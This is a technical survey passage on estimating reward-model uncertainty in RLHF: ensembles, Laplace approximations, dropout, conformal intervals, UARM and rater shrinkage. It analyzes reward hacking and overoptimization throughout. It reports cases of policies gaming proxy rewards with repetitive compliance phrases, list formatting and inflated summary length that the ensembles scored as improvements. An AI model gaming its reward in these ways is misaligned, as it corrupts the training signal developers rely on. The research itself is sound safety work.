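Training many full-size models is expensive, so developers often share most of the network among ensemble members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten heads on one 2-billion-parameter model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and still found that the heads disagreed on benchmark tasks. In other ensembles, each member has its own adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

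When reward heads share a network, their disagreement can understate the uncertainty. If the network gives a table with an invented drug dose nearly the same features as any other neat table, every head gives it a similar high score and the disagreement is small. Adapters can change the features, but they all start from the same pretrained model.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble predicts the ensemble's error. They fine-tuned up to 42 copies of a small language model, each with a new last layer, on comparisons of summaries. A simulated labeler trained on the full set of human labels supplied the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Using disagreement to choose which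 comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, so a reward model can be well calibrated even when its uncertainty estimates don't predict its errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They studied only one narrow task, and the models were small by current standards.

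Newer evidence supports their suspicion. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement about the next token among separately trained language models. Models that shared more of their training before separating disagreed less. This is a limitation for adapter ensembles, whose members separate only at the end of training.

Disagreement also shrank as the models grew. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a typical member's avoidable error into a part due to disagreement, which averaging the members removes, and a part the members share. In one family of models, making the models ten times larger reduced the disagreement part by about 31% and the shared part by about 42%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error.

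*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that the disagreement may be smaller because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averages m independent predictors, the variance between members is 1/m of the variance between predictors. The paper illustrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees. Adding trees to each forest made the forests agree more, even without new data.

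### Errors that all the members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can be a poor guide to error. Suppose each of J members has an error made up of a part that all members share and an independent part of its own. Then

error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance/J,

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J.

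With five members, this gives:

| Shared variance | Own variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Each member is equally inaccurate in all three cases, but the ensemble that disagrees least has the largest error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the shared part of their error. Suppose every member adds a point to responses that flatter the user. The scores would be the same if flattery really made responses a point better and the members had made no such error. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as expert ratings. But an outside judge also makes mistakes, and these look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other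 and of the ensemble's.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from a single trained model.

1. Put a normal prior on the parameters and find their most probable values.
2. Measure how sharply the loss curves around those values. If many labels determine a parameter, changing it raises the loss steeply.
3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of these curvatures.
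4. For a response with features z and a linear head, take √(zᵀH⁻¹z) as the standard deviation of the score.

In the earlier analysis of ridge regularization, λ_j measured the evidence about direction j, κ was the strength of the prior, and Z was λ_j/(λ_j + κ). The curvature in that direction is λ_j + κ, so the variance of the weight is 1/(λ_j + κ), which equals the prior variance 1/κ times 1 − Z. When κ is 10, the standard deviation is 0.02 for the weight on length (λ = 2,000), 0.28 for the weight on stating a dose (λ = 2.4), and 0.32 for the weight on a feature that no comparison involves. Of the methods described here, estimating the variance from the curvature is closest to credibility weighting.

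The number of entries in H is the square of the number of parameters, which is far too many for a whole language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore applies the method only to the last layer. That layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, few enough to calculate exactly.

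*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the approximation to LoRA weights instead. It treats the score as a linear function of the adapter weights near their trained values. The gradient of the score with respect to those weights then replaces z in the formula, so the uncertainty reflects more of the network than its last layer.

Both versions cover only parameter values close to one trained solution. They leave out very different networks that might fit the labels equally well but score an unfamiliar response differently.

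### Dropout and mean-variance heads

Dropout switches off a random fraction p of a layer's features at each training step and scales up the rest. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. The model scores the same response with, say, 20 random selections of features, and the standard deviation of the results is the uncertainty estimate. For a linear head with weights w_j and features z_j, the variance is

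[p/(1 − p)] × Σ (w_j × z_j)².

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, so more labels can change dropout's estimate only by changing the weights, and nothing ensures that the weights are larger where labels are scarce. If a developer quadruples the labels and the weights stay the same, dropout's estimate of the uncertainty stays the same, whereas the Laplace estimate would fall by about half in a well-labeled direction.

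A mean-variance head outputs an average score and a variance for each response. Training treats the score as a random draw from a distribution with that mean and variance, and larger variances move the predicted preference toward 50%. *RewardUQ* points out that this variance describes noise, not a lack of data. If raters' tastes in jokes differ, the variance can stay large no matter how many labels there are.

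Still, the variance may rise on unfamiliar inputs. In image experiments by Kang and colleagues, it rose toward that of the best constant prediction, which reflects the spread of all the training labels, not the number of labels on similar inputs. The variance is also hard to estimate from comparisons. For example, a score gap of 1 with no variance and a gap of 2 with a variance of about 7.6 both predict that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time.

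The earlier example of two evenly matched jokes shows that the predicted gap can't measure epistemic uncertainty, though some developers use it to measure uncertainty.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- 20 small neural-network heads on one fixed language model
- eight LoRA adapters
- a linear head with a Laplace approximation
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples, on a model trained by direct preference optimization

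The researchers trained on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork data set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000). They tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout took too much compute to test on models above 4 billion parameters.

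Each method gives every response an interval, equal to its score plus or minus β times its uncertainty. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If w is the model's accuracy, its ranking score is

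CT/(w + 0.2 × (1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2 × w).

This score is supposed to balance accuracy and confidence, but it can favor a model with no useful uncertainty estimate. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Accuracy | CT | CF | Accuracy when confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on some pairs | 80% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 0.37 |
| Confident on every pair | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.40 |

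The model that is always confident gets the higher ranking score, although its confidence carries no information. If its accuracy rose to 90%, its ranking score would rise to 0.62.

The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small neural-network heads did better on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Starting from a reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the two methods that keep the language model fixed. Those two did worse than adapters and dropout when the starting model was general-purpose. Ranking scores improved with model size, but the gains shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

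A higher ranking score doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimates improved, because a better starting model also predicts preferences better. With a Skywork starting model, the linear head's uncertainty estimate is based only on the new comparisons, not the 26 million that shaped its features.

The comparison between methods has other weaknesses. It used a β of 2 for the small heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the linear head. The linear head's formulas also imply two different priors. With n training comparisons, the prior variance behind its uncertainty is n times the prior variance used to shrink its scores. The test for overlapping intervals also ignores errors that two responses share, so two answers about the same obscure drug may both have wide intervals even if the labels clearly favor one of them.

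### Measures of calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare the average prediction in each group with the actual win rate. They then average the absolute differences, weighted by group size. *RewardUQ* adds a bound calibration error. This metric uses the lowest preference probability that the intervals allow and counts only groups in which the actual win rate falls below that probability.

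For general-purpose models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01. Across all settings, bound errors mostly stayed below 0.04 but rose sharply for the small neural-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

An uninformative model can score perfectly on both measures. If it predicts 50% for every pair, its calibration error is zero once researchers count each pair in both orders. If its interval for every preference runs from 0% to 100%, its bound error is also zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore relies on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A model that predicts 80% and is right 80% of the time gets a better score, 0.16.

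### From held-out labels to the policy's responses

Developers usually check calibration on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. This shows whether the model's probabilities are right on average for that mix of responses, but the average can hide large errors in regions with few labels.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance of winning for 1,000 held-out pairs. Of these, 950 are of familiar kinds, and the favored response wins 92% of the time. The other 50 are unfamiliar, and it wins only 52% of the time. The overall win rate is exactly 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If policy training then makes unfamiliar responses more common, the same predictions become badly overconfident:

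| Share of pairs that are unfamiliar | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |

The reward-model generalization gap is Zhao's term for the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the optimized policy's responses. A developer can look for signs of this gap by grouping held-out pairs by estimated uncertainty instead of predicted probability. If the uncertainty estimates are good, accuracy should be lower than predicted mainly in the most uncertain groups. But this check can't cover kinds of response that first appear during policy training.

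The reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was slightly too cautious on ordinary mathematics problems in the test described earlier. The researchers had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty, and it became overconfident when they trained only on problems the policy usually failed. Its average predicted chance of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

Even on the hard problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 89% of the time. Recalibrating all the scores together, which wouldn't change their ranking, may therefore correct much of the overconfidence. The training runs were short, and the overconfidence appeared with harder prompts, so the results provide little evidence about the strange responses that heavy optimization can produce.

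A process reward model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, so the correct score depends on the policy that completes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the error for the policy that produced the training data from the error caused by switching policies. If the original policy would succeed 70% of the time and a weaker one 40%, a perfect estimate for the original is 30 percentage points too high for the weaker one. In tests with a weaker policy, the reward model overestimated success, and by more on unfamiliar problems. An ensemble trained on the original policy's data wouldn't reveal this error, since every member would learn to predict 70%.

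Formal guarantees depend on similar assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses held-out data to set the width of its conformal intervals. The standard guarantee for such intervals requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v × log K) on average, where v limits the spread of the ensemble's errors. Their proof also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero given the earlier responses and scores. Reinforcement learning is likely to violate this condition. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, the policy learns to write more of them, so the errors on its new answers are positive on average.

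## Experiments that act on estimated uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate that predicts errors only weakly can still be useful if acting on it leads to better responses. Researchers have tested this by lowering the scores of uncertain responses before choosing a response, by giving uncertain responses less influence on policy training, and by collecting labels where a reward model is unsure. Most of the methods use pessimism, and only one, UARM, shrinks scores toward an average.

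### Ensembles with a simulated labeler

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted Gao and colleagues' simulated experiment to ensembles. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. An ensemble usually had five proxies of the same size, which differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed.

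They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five, called the worst case
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

The lowest of five normally distributed scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so the worst case resembles a lower confidence bound with α of about 1.2.

Best-of-n used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With proxies of 44 million parameters, all three kinds of ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a typical single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain mean has no penalty for disagreement, so much of the gain must have come from averaging. The penalty mattered more with noisy labels, where the gold score eventually fell with the mean but not with either of the other two ensembles.

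Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the policy's final gold score.

The penalty seems to have helped by keeping the policy among responses on which the five proxies agreed. With noisy labels, training a policy on the mean score raised the variance among the proxies about 2.5-fold, whereas training on the variance-penalized score raised it by only about 20%. But all five proxies had learned from the same labels, including the same wrong ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

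### Errors that all the members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

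The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The labels were enough to determine how to score ordinary responses, but not the unusual ones that might score highest.

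Gleave and Irving had suspected that ensemble members with the same pretraining were too similar, and this experiment supports that suspicion. When best-of-n used a typical single reward model to choose summaries, a larger reward model scored them higher than the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. As in the simulated experiment, the plain mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules.

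During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. However, the larger model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, they found more overoptimization.

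They also identified five habits that the policies developed and that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- Chat answers took the form of lists about half the time, although only about 8% of labeled answers did.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

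The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They say ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses.

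Counting labels might not have revealed the error with lists either. The chat reward models trained on about 22,000 comparisons, which should have included roughly 3,500 answers that were lists. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so when only one of the two answers was a list, it won about half the time. The labels therefore gave no general reason to favor lists. Because there were so many of these labels, a credibility factor for lists as a group would have been close to 1 and left the error in place, unless the policy's lists differed from the labeled ones and the grouping reflected that difference.

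Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one shared network produced about the same gold scores in reinforcement learning as three full reward models. The evidence is mixed, since *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted overoptimization better than ensembles of heads.

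### A Bayesian penalty in best-of-n

Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation for adapters in almost the same simulated setting, with a proxy of 70 million parameters. In their extreme example of overoptimization, a policy trained without any penalty was asked for a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

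In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ranking responses by the proxy's score alone eventually lowered the gold score. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from that score improved the results considerably, and the variance worked slightly better. The results appear mainly as graphs, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. An ensemble also did much better than a single proxy, and applying the Laplace penalty to every member improved it further, which suggests that the Laplace estimate adds something that averaging doesn't provide.

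Their formula for the combined penalty treats the members' errors as independent. With five equally uncertain members, it makes the standard deviation of the average 55% smaller than one member's. But a Laplace approximation measures the uncertainty left by limited labels, and all the members learned from the same labels, so their errors aren't independent. Similarly, analyzing a fleet's 20 car-years of data five times doesn't produce 100 car-years of data. The mistake has little effect on the ranking, because the researchers tried a range of penalty strengths and a stronger penalty can offset it. The mistake would matter if a developer used the standard deviation to calculate a credibility factor.

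### Caution and typical responses

Yu and colleagues call their method *caution* because it reverses a technique that rewards learning agents for curiosity. It needs only one reward model:

1. Take the features that the reward model's first ten layers compute for a response.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict those features on typical responses. Here these were up to 5,000 of the policy's own answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.
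3. For a new response, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

The second network should make its worst predictions on responses unlike those it trained on. Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter policy on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems from MATH-500, and difficult reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. They sampled up to 512 responses per problem and checked the chosen one against the correct answer. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples and, in parentheses, the best accuracy at any number of samples.

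| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but the penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination. On the other two tests, adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. (The paper gives the penalty's weight in the combined score as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. A separate test on GSM8K suggests 0.8, since a weight of 0.2 gave an accuracy of only 72.5% with 512 samples.)

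The penalty measures how closely a response resembles the policy's usual answers and contains no direct information about what people prefer, so these results suggest that choosing typical responses explains most of the benefit. This is plausible for problems with one correct answer, because correct solutions tend to resemble each other while wrong ones can differ in many ways. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, works for the same reason. Yu and colleagues compared caution with three other selection methods but not with majority voting.

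Some of the gain also came from formatting. The instructions required the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, the penalty alone at least removes badly formatted answers. In one of their examples, the response the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, incorrect, and missing the required ending. Formatting may also help explain the reward model's 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Still, the penalty did more than undo the reward model's harm on that test. The figures in parentheses include a sample size of one, where no selection takes place, so a single response was right at most about 17% of the time, compared with 22% for the penalty alone.

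The prediction error is an unreliable measure of scarce evidence because the second network never uses preference labels. A familiar-looking response gets a small penalty even if labelers never compared anything like it, and a well-labeled response gets a large penalty if the policy rarely writes that way. The penalty also depends on the size of the second network. More elaborate versions of that network predicted the features about twice as accurately but led to worse choices of response, apparently because they predicted unusual features well too.

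With 512 samples, Yu and colleagues reached 81.0% accuracy using the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% using features from a randomly initialized network. They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that quality depends only on features the reward model has learned correctly, so avoiding unusual features never lowers quality. In open-ended writing, an answer may be excellent because it is unusual, and caution would then remove some of the responses that best-of-n should find.

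### UARM and its credibility weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes UARM, a method for use with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt. The paper starts with an example prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a long, repetitive one scores 20. The average score across all four responses is 9, so GRPO gives the concise answer a training signal of −0.15 and the repetitive one 1.66.

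UARM's reward model learns from numerical ratings and outputs several quantiles of the rating a response is likely to receive. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below 90% of the time. Training for this quantile penalizes each point of underestimation nine times as heavily as a point of overestimation. UARM uses the median as the score.

A *conformal* step then turns the quantiles into an interval that should contain the actual rating 90% of the time:

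1. For each response in a held-out calibration set, find the shortest stretch of neighboring quantiles that contains the actual rating, and count the gaps between quantiles that it covers.
2. Sort these counts. With 999 calibration responses, take the 900th smallest.
3. For a new response, use the shortest stretch with that many gaps as the interval.

If the new response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, its count is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. That count therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen count, in which case the interval contains the rating.

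UARM uses the width of the interval to estimate how noisy a score is. Suppose response i has a score r_i equal to its true quality plus independent noise with variance σ_i². The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly the variance of true quality plus the average noise variance. Subtracting gives

signal variance = max(0, variance of the scores − average of σ_i²).

With μ as the group's average score, the new training signal is

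w_i × (r_i − μ) / √(signal variance), where w_i = signal variance / (signal variance + σ_i²).

This is the credibility factor for unequal noise, with the signal variance as τ², so UARM shrinks each score toward the average for its prompt. UARM estimates τ² by the same subtraction that actuaries use, although the paper doesn't mention credibility theory.

In the example, suppose the repetitive answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 4 each. The scores have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 28, which leaves a signal variance of 16.

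| Response | Score | Weight | GRPO signal | UARM signal | UARM signal with a weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 8 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| Repetitive | 20 | 0.14 | 1.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

UARM greatly reduces the reward for the repetitive answer but still discourages the concise one. The concise answer's score is below the group's average, and a positive weight can't change the sign of the difference. The average is too high because UARM counts the unreliable score of 20 as much as the others. Following Bühlmann and Straub, one could weight the average by the credibility factors too. The average would then fall from 9 to 6.1, and the concise answer would get a positive signal.

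The formula has other weaknesses. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. The estimated signal variance will then often be zero, and when it is, the prompt will have almost no effect on training. Even with the right divisor, a handful of responses is too few to estimate the signal variance well. When all the scores are equally noisy, the formula gives GRPO's signal multiplied by √w, although the paper describes UARM as equivalent to GRPO in this case. The multiplier gives less weight to prompts with noisier scores, which is reasonable but changes the training.

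### What the interval measures

A credibility factor uses the variance of a group's average, v/n, which falls as the number of observations grows. UARM's interval describes the spread of individual ratings, which is closer to v, so it can stay wide even with many labels. Where labels are few, the network may extrapolate a narrow interval because nothing in the data corrects it. UARM's weights may therefore be more reliable at discounting responses that raters disagree about than responses in regions with few labels.

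The paper tests UARM only on predicting ratings. Each method picked the half of the test responses about which it was most certain, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in those responses' ratings it explained:

| Data set | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best alternative | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 40% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
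| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

UARM came first on all three, usually by a small margin. This shows that it can find responses whose ratings it predicts well. It is less clear that the intervals explain the result, since each method made its own predictions and chose its own half. The abstract also mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training, which the paper largely leaves to future work.

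Policy training would also test the assumption of exchangeability. The calibration responses come from the same source as the training data, whereas an optimized policy writes responses that earn high scores. Selection alone can break the guarantee. In the earlier example, where quality and noise both had a variance of 1, an interval of 1.645 on either side of the raw score contains the true quality for 90% of randomly sampled responses, but for only about 75% of best-of-10 winners and about 20% of best-of-1,000 winners.

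Intervals that were accurate for every individual response would remain accurate under this selection. The paper proves that UARM's intervals approach this ideal as the amount of data grows, but the proof assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that the learned quantiles are nearly correct. Those assumptions are least plausible for the unfamiliar responses that policy training produces. The weights could still help without exact coverage, as long as the intervals are wider where the scores are less accurate. A developer could check this by collecting ratings of the current policy's responses, and could use the same ratings to recalibrate the intervals.

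*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports results from training policies in grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The method reduces the weight of a reward when value networks or simulated annotators disagree about it, and the paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The paper assumes that the proxy's expected error is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in language models are counterexamples, because the reward models agreed on errors large enough to transform the policy's writing.

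### Collecting labels where they are thin

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide what people should label next. Credibility theory gives a simple estimate of what a label is worth. After n labels, the remaining variance in a group's estimate is τ² × K/(n + K), so one more label reduces it by

τ² × K / [(n + K)(n + K + 1)].

In the earlier design, K was 50 comparisons, and there were 12 comparisons of drug-dose tables and 800 of symptom explanations. Adding one comparison of dose tables would reduce the variance of that group's slope about 185 times as much as adding one comparison of symptom explanations would reduce the variance of the explanation group's slope.

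The best allocation of labels also depends on how often the policy writes each kind of response. If τ² and K are the same for every group, the average variance over the policy's responses is lowest when n + K is proportional to the square root of the group's frequency, because moving a label from one group to another then gives no further reduction. For example, suppose K is 50 and a developer has 1,000 labels to divide between a common kind of response and one that is 100 times rarer. Random sampling would give the rare kind about 10 labels, while the best allocation gives it 50.

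Cercola and colleagues tested a way of choosing comparisons that doesn't require groups. Their policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a Laplace approximation gives each one a distribution of possible scores. They draw a score at random from each distribution and take the response with the highest draw, so an uncertain response can be selected even if its average score is lower. They then choose a second response to compare with it, favoring other high-scoring responses when the parameter α is 1 and picking the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain when α is 0.

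The policy and reward model each started from a language model with 70 million parameters, and another reward model played the part of the labeler. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted the simulated labeler's choice on new prompts:

| Comparisons labeled | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
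| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Choosing the pairs helped in every case, whereas Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using ensemble disagreement to select comparisons. But the accuracies are low and the results are noisy. With random pairs, the reward model did slightly worse after 3,500 labels than after 1,400, and the largest improvement comes from a single run.

At the larger budget, the rule that chose the most uncertain rival improved accuracy least, and the rule that compared two strong candidates improved it most. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploring uncertain responses becomes less useful once the reward model is fairly accurate. That explanation is doubtful because the model's accuracy was about 60%. The most uncertain pairs may instead have included odd responses whose labels revealed little about other pairs. Comparing strong candidates also provides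 labels for the kinds of responses a policy is likely to produce next, which could matter more for overoptimization than for average accuracy. The experiment can't settle this because Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of the policy's responses.

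## Shrinkage for raters and users with few ratings

A developer who applies credibility weights to regions of behavior has to decide which responses belong together. Raters are easier to work with because each label comes from one person, so the developer can count each person's labels. PEBS, Raj's method for adjusting scores to individual raters, is the most direct test of shrinkage in reward modeling so far, and it applies empirical Bayes to raters almost exactly as an actuary would.

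### How PEBS works

People use rating scales differently. One rater gives most decent answers 80 out of 100, while another rarely goes above 60. PEBS keeps a single reward model and adjusts its scores to each rater's habits:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater j, fit a straight line, rating = a_j × score + b_j, to that person's own ratings. The slope a_j measures how strongly the ratings respond to the model's score, and the offset b_j measures how generous the rater is.
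3. Calculate the sampling variance of each fitted slope, V_j = σ²/(n_j × s_j²). Here σ² is the noise variance of a single rating, n_j is the number of ratings, and s_j² is the variance of the scores of the responses that person rated.
4. Estimate the variance τ² of the true slopes as actuaries do, by subtracting the average V_j from the variance of the fitted slopes.
5. Average the fitted slopes, weighting each by 1/V_j, to get the population slope.
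6. Set Z_j = τ²/(τ² + V_j) and replace the rater's slope with Z_j × a_j + (1 − Z_j) × (population slope).

The offsets go through the same steps with their own variances.

Raj's main test uses PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the answers out of 100. The estimated noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points, and the true offsets have a variance of 115.7. K for offsets is therefore 23.5²/115.7, or about 4.8 ratings. If a rater's six ratings average 15 points above the shared line, Z is 0.56 and PEBS raises its predictions for that rater by about 8 points. Slopes need more evidence. Their estimated variance is 26.2, so if the scores have a variance of 1, K is about 21 ratings and six ratings give a Z of only 0.22. (The noise figure is the spread around one line for everybody, which includes real differences among raters, so these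 weights are probably somewhat too low.)

### Results on PRISM

Raj included 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, and measured how well each method predicted ratings it hadn't used:

| Calibration | Root-mean-square error | Compared with one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
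| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The 95% interval for the 8.58% improvement is 7.59% to 9.42%. Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinking those lines lowers the error by only another 1.7%. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, whereas PEBS beat it with as few as five.

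The offsets account for most of the gain. Shrinking only the offsets lowered the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes lowered it by 0.74%. The improvement from the offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. So PEBS mainly estimates how generous each rater is, which helps predict a rating but not which of two responses the person prefers.

PEBS also lowered the logistic loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of comparisons produced the gain. The gain must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels out when one person compares two responses. Raj instead attributes it to raters with unusual offsets.

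### Replications and stricter tests

The gain was 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. It was only 1.21% when Raj grouped the ratings in another data set, OASST2, by author. Three reward models all gave gains on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

Random splits can make prediction too easy, because ratings from the same conversation may end up in both the fitting data and the test data. When Raj fitted PEBS to the earliest 80% of the ratings and tested it on the rest, the gain was 7.55%. When each test used a conversation left out of the fit, the gain fell to 5.88%, which is probably the best guide to how well PEBS would predict ratings in a new conversation.

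Having many raters makes the variance estimates reliable. In Raj's simulations, using the estimated variance of the slopes instead of the true variance raised the expected squared error of the shrunken slopes by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and about 4% with 100.

### Why the rankings stay the same

PEBS can't change which response a reward model prefers for a rater whose slope is positive, because the rater's new score is an increasing linear function of the old one. Pairwise accuracy on PRISM was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. One rater had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which would reverse the order for that person. Averaging the corrected scores over all raters doesn't change the order, because the average is also an increasing function of the same shared score.

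Raj argues that the size of the scores still matters in policy training, and reports a small test in one sentence. Reinforcement learning against the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, but training with PEBS did not. The difference in a judge's reward was 2.16, with an interval that excluded zero. It isn't clear why shrinkage would have this effect, because for a single rater the correction is equivalent to a different KL penalty, so both rewards have the same best policy at the same divergence. The difference may come from combining raters with different slopes or from the details of training, so the test is weak evidence that shrinkage itself prevents overoptimization.

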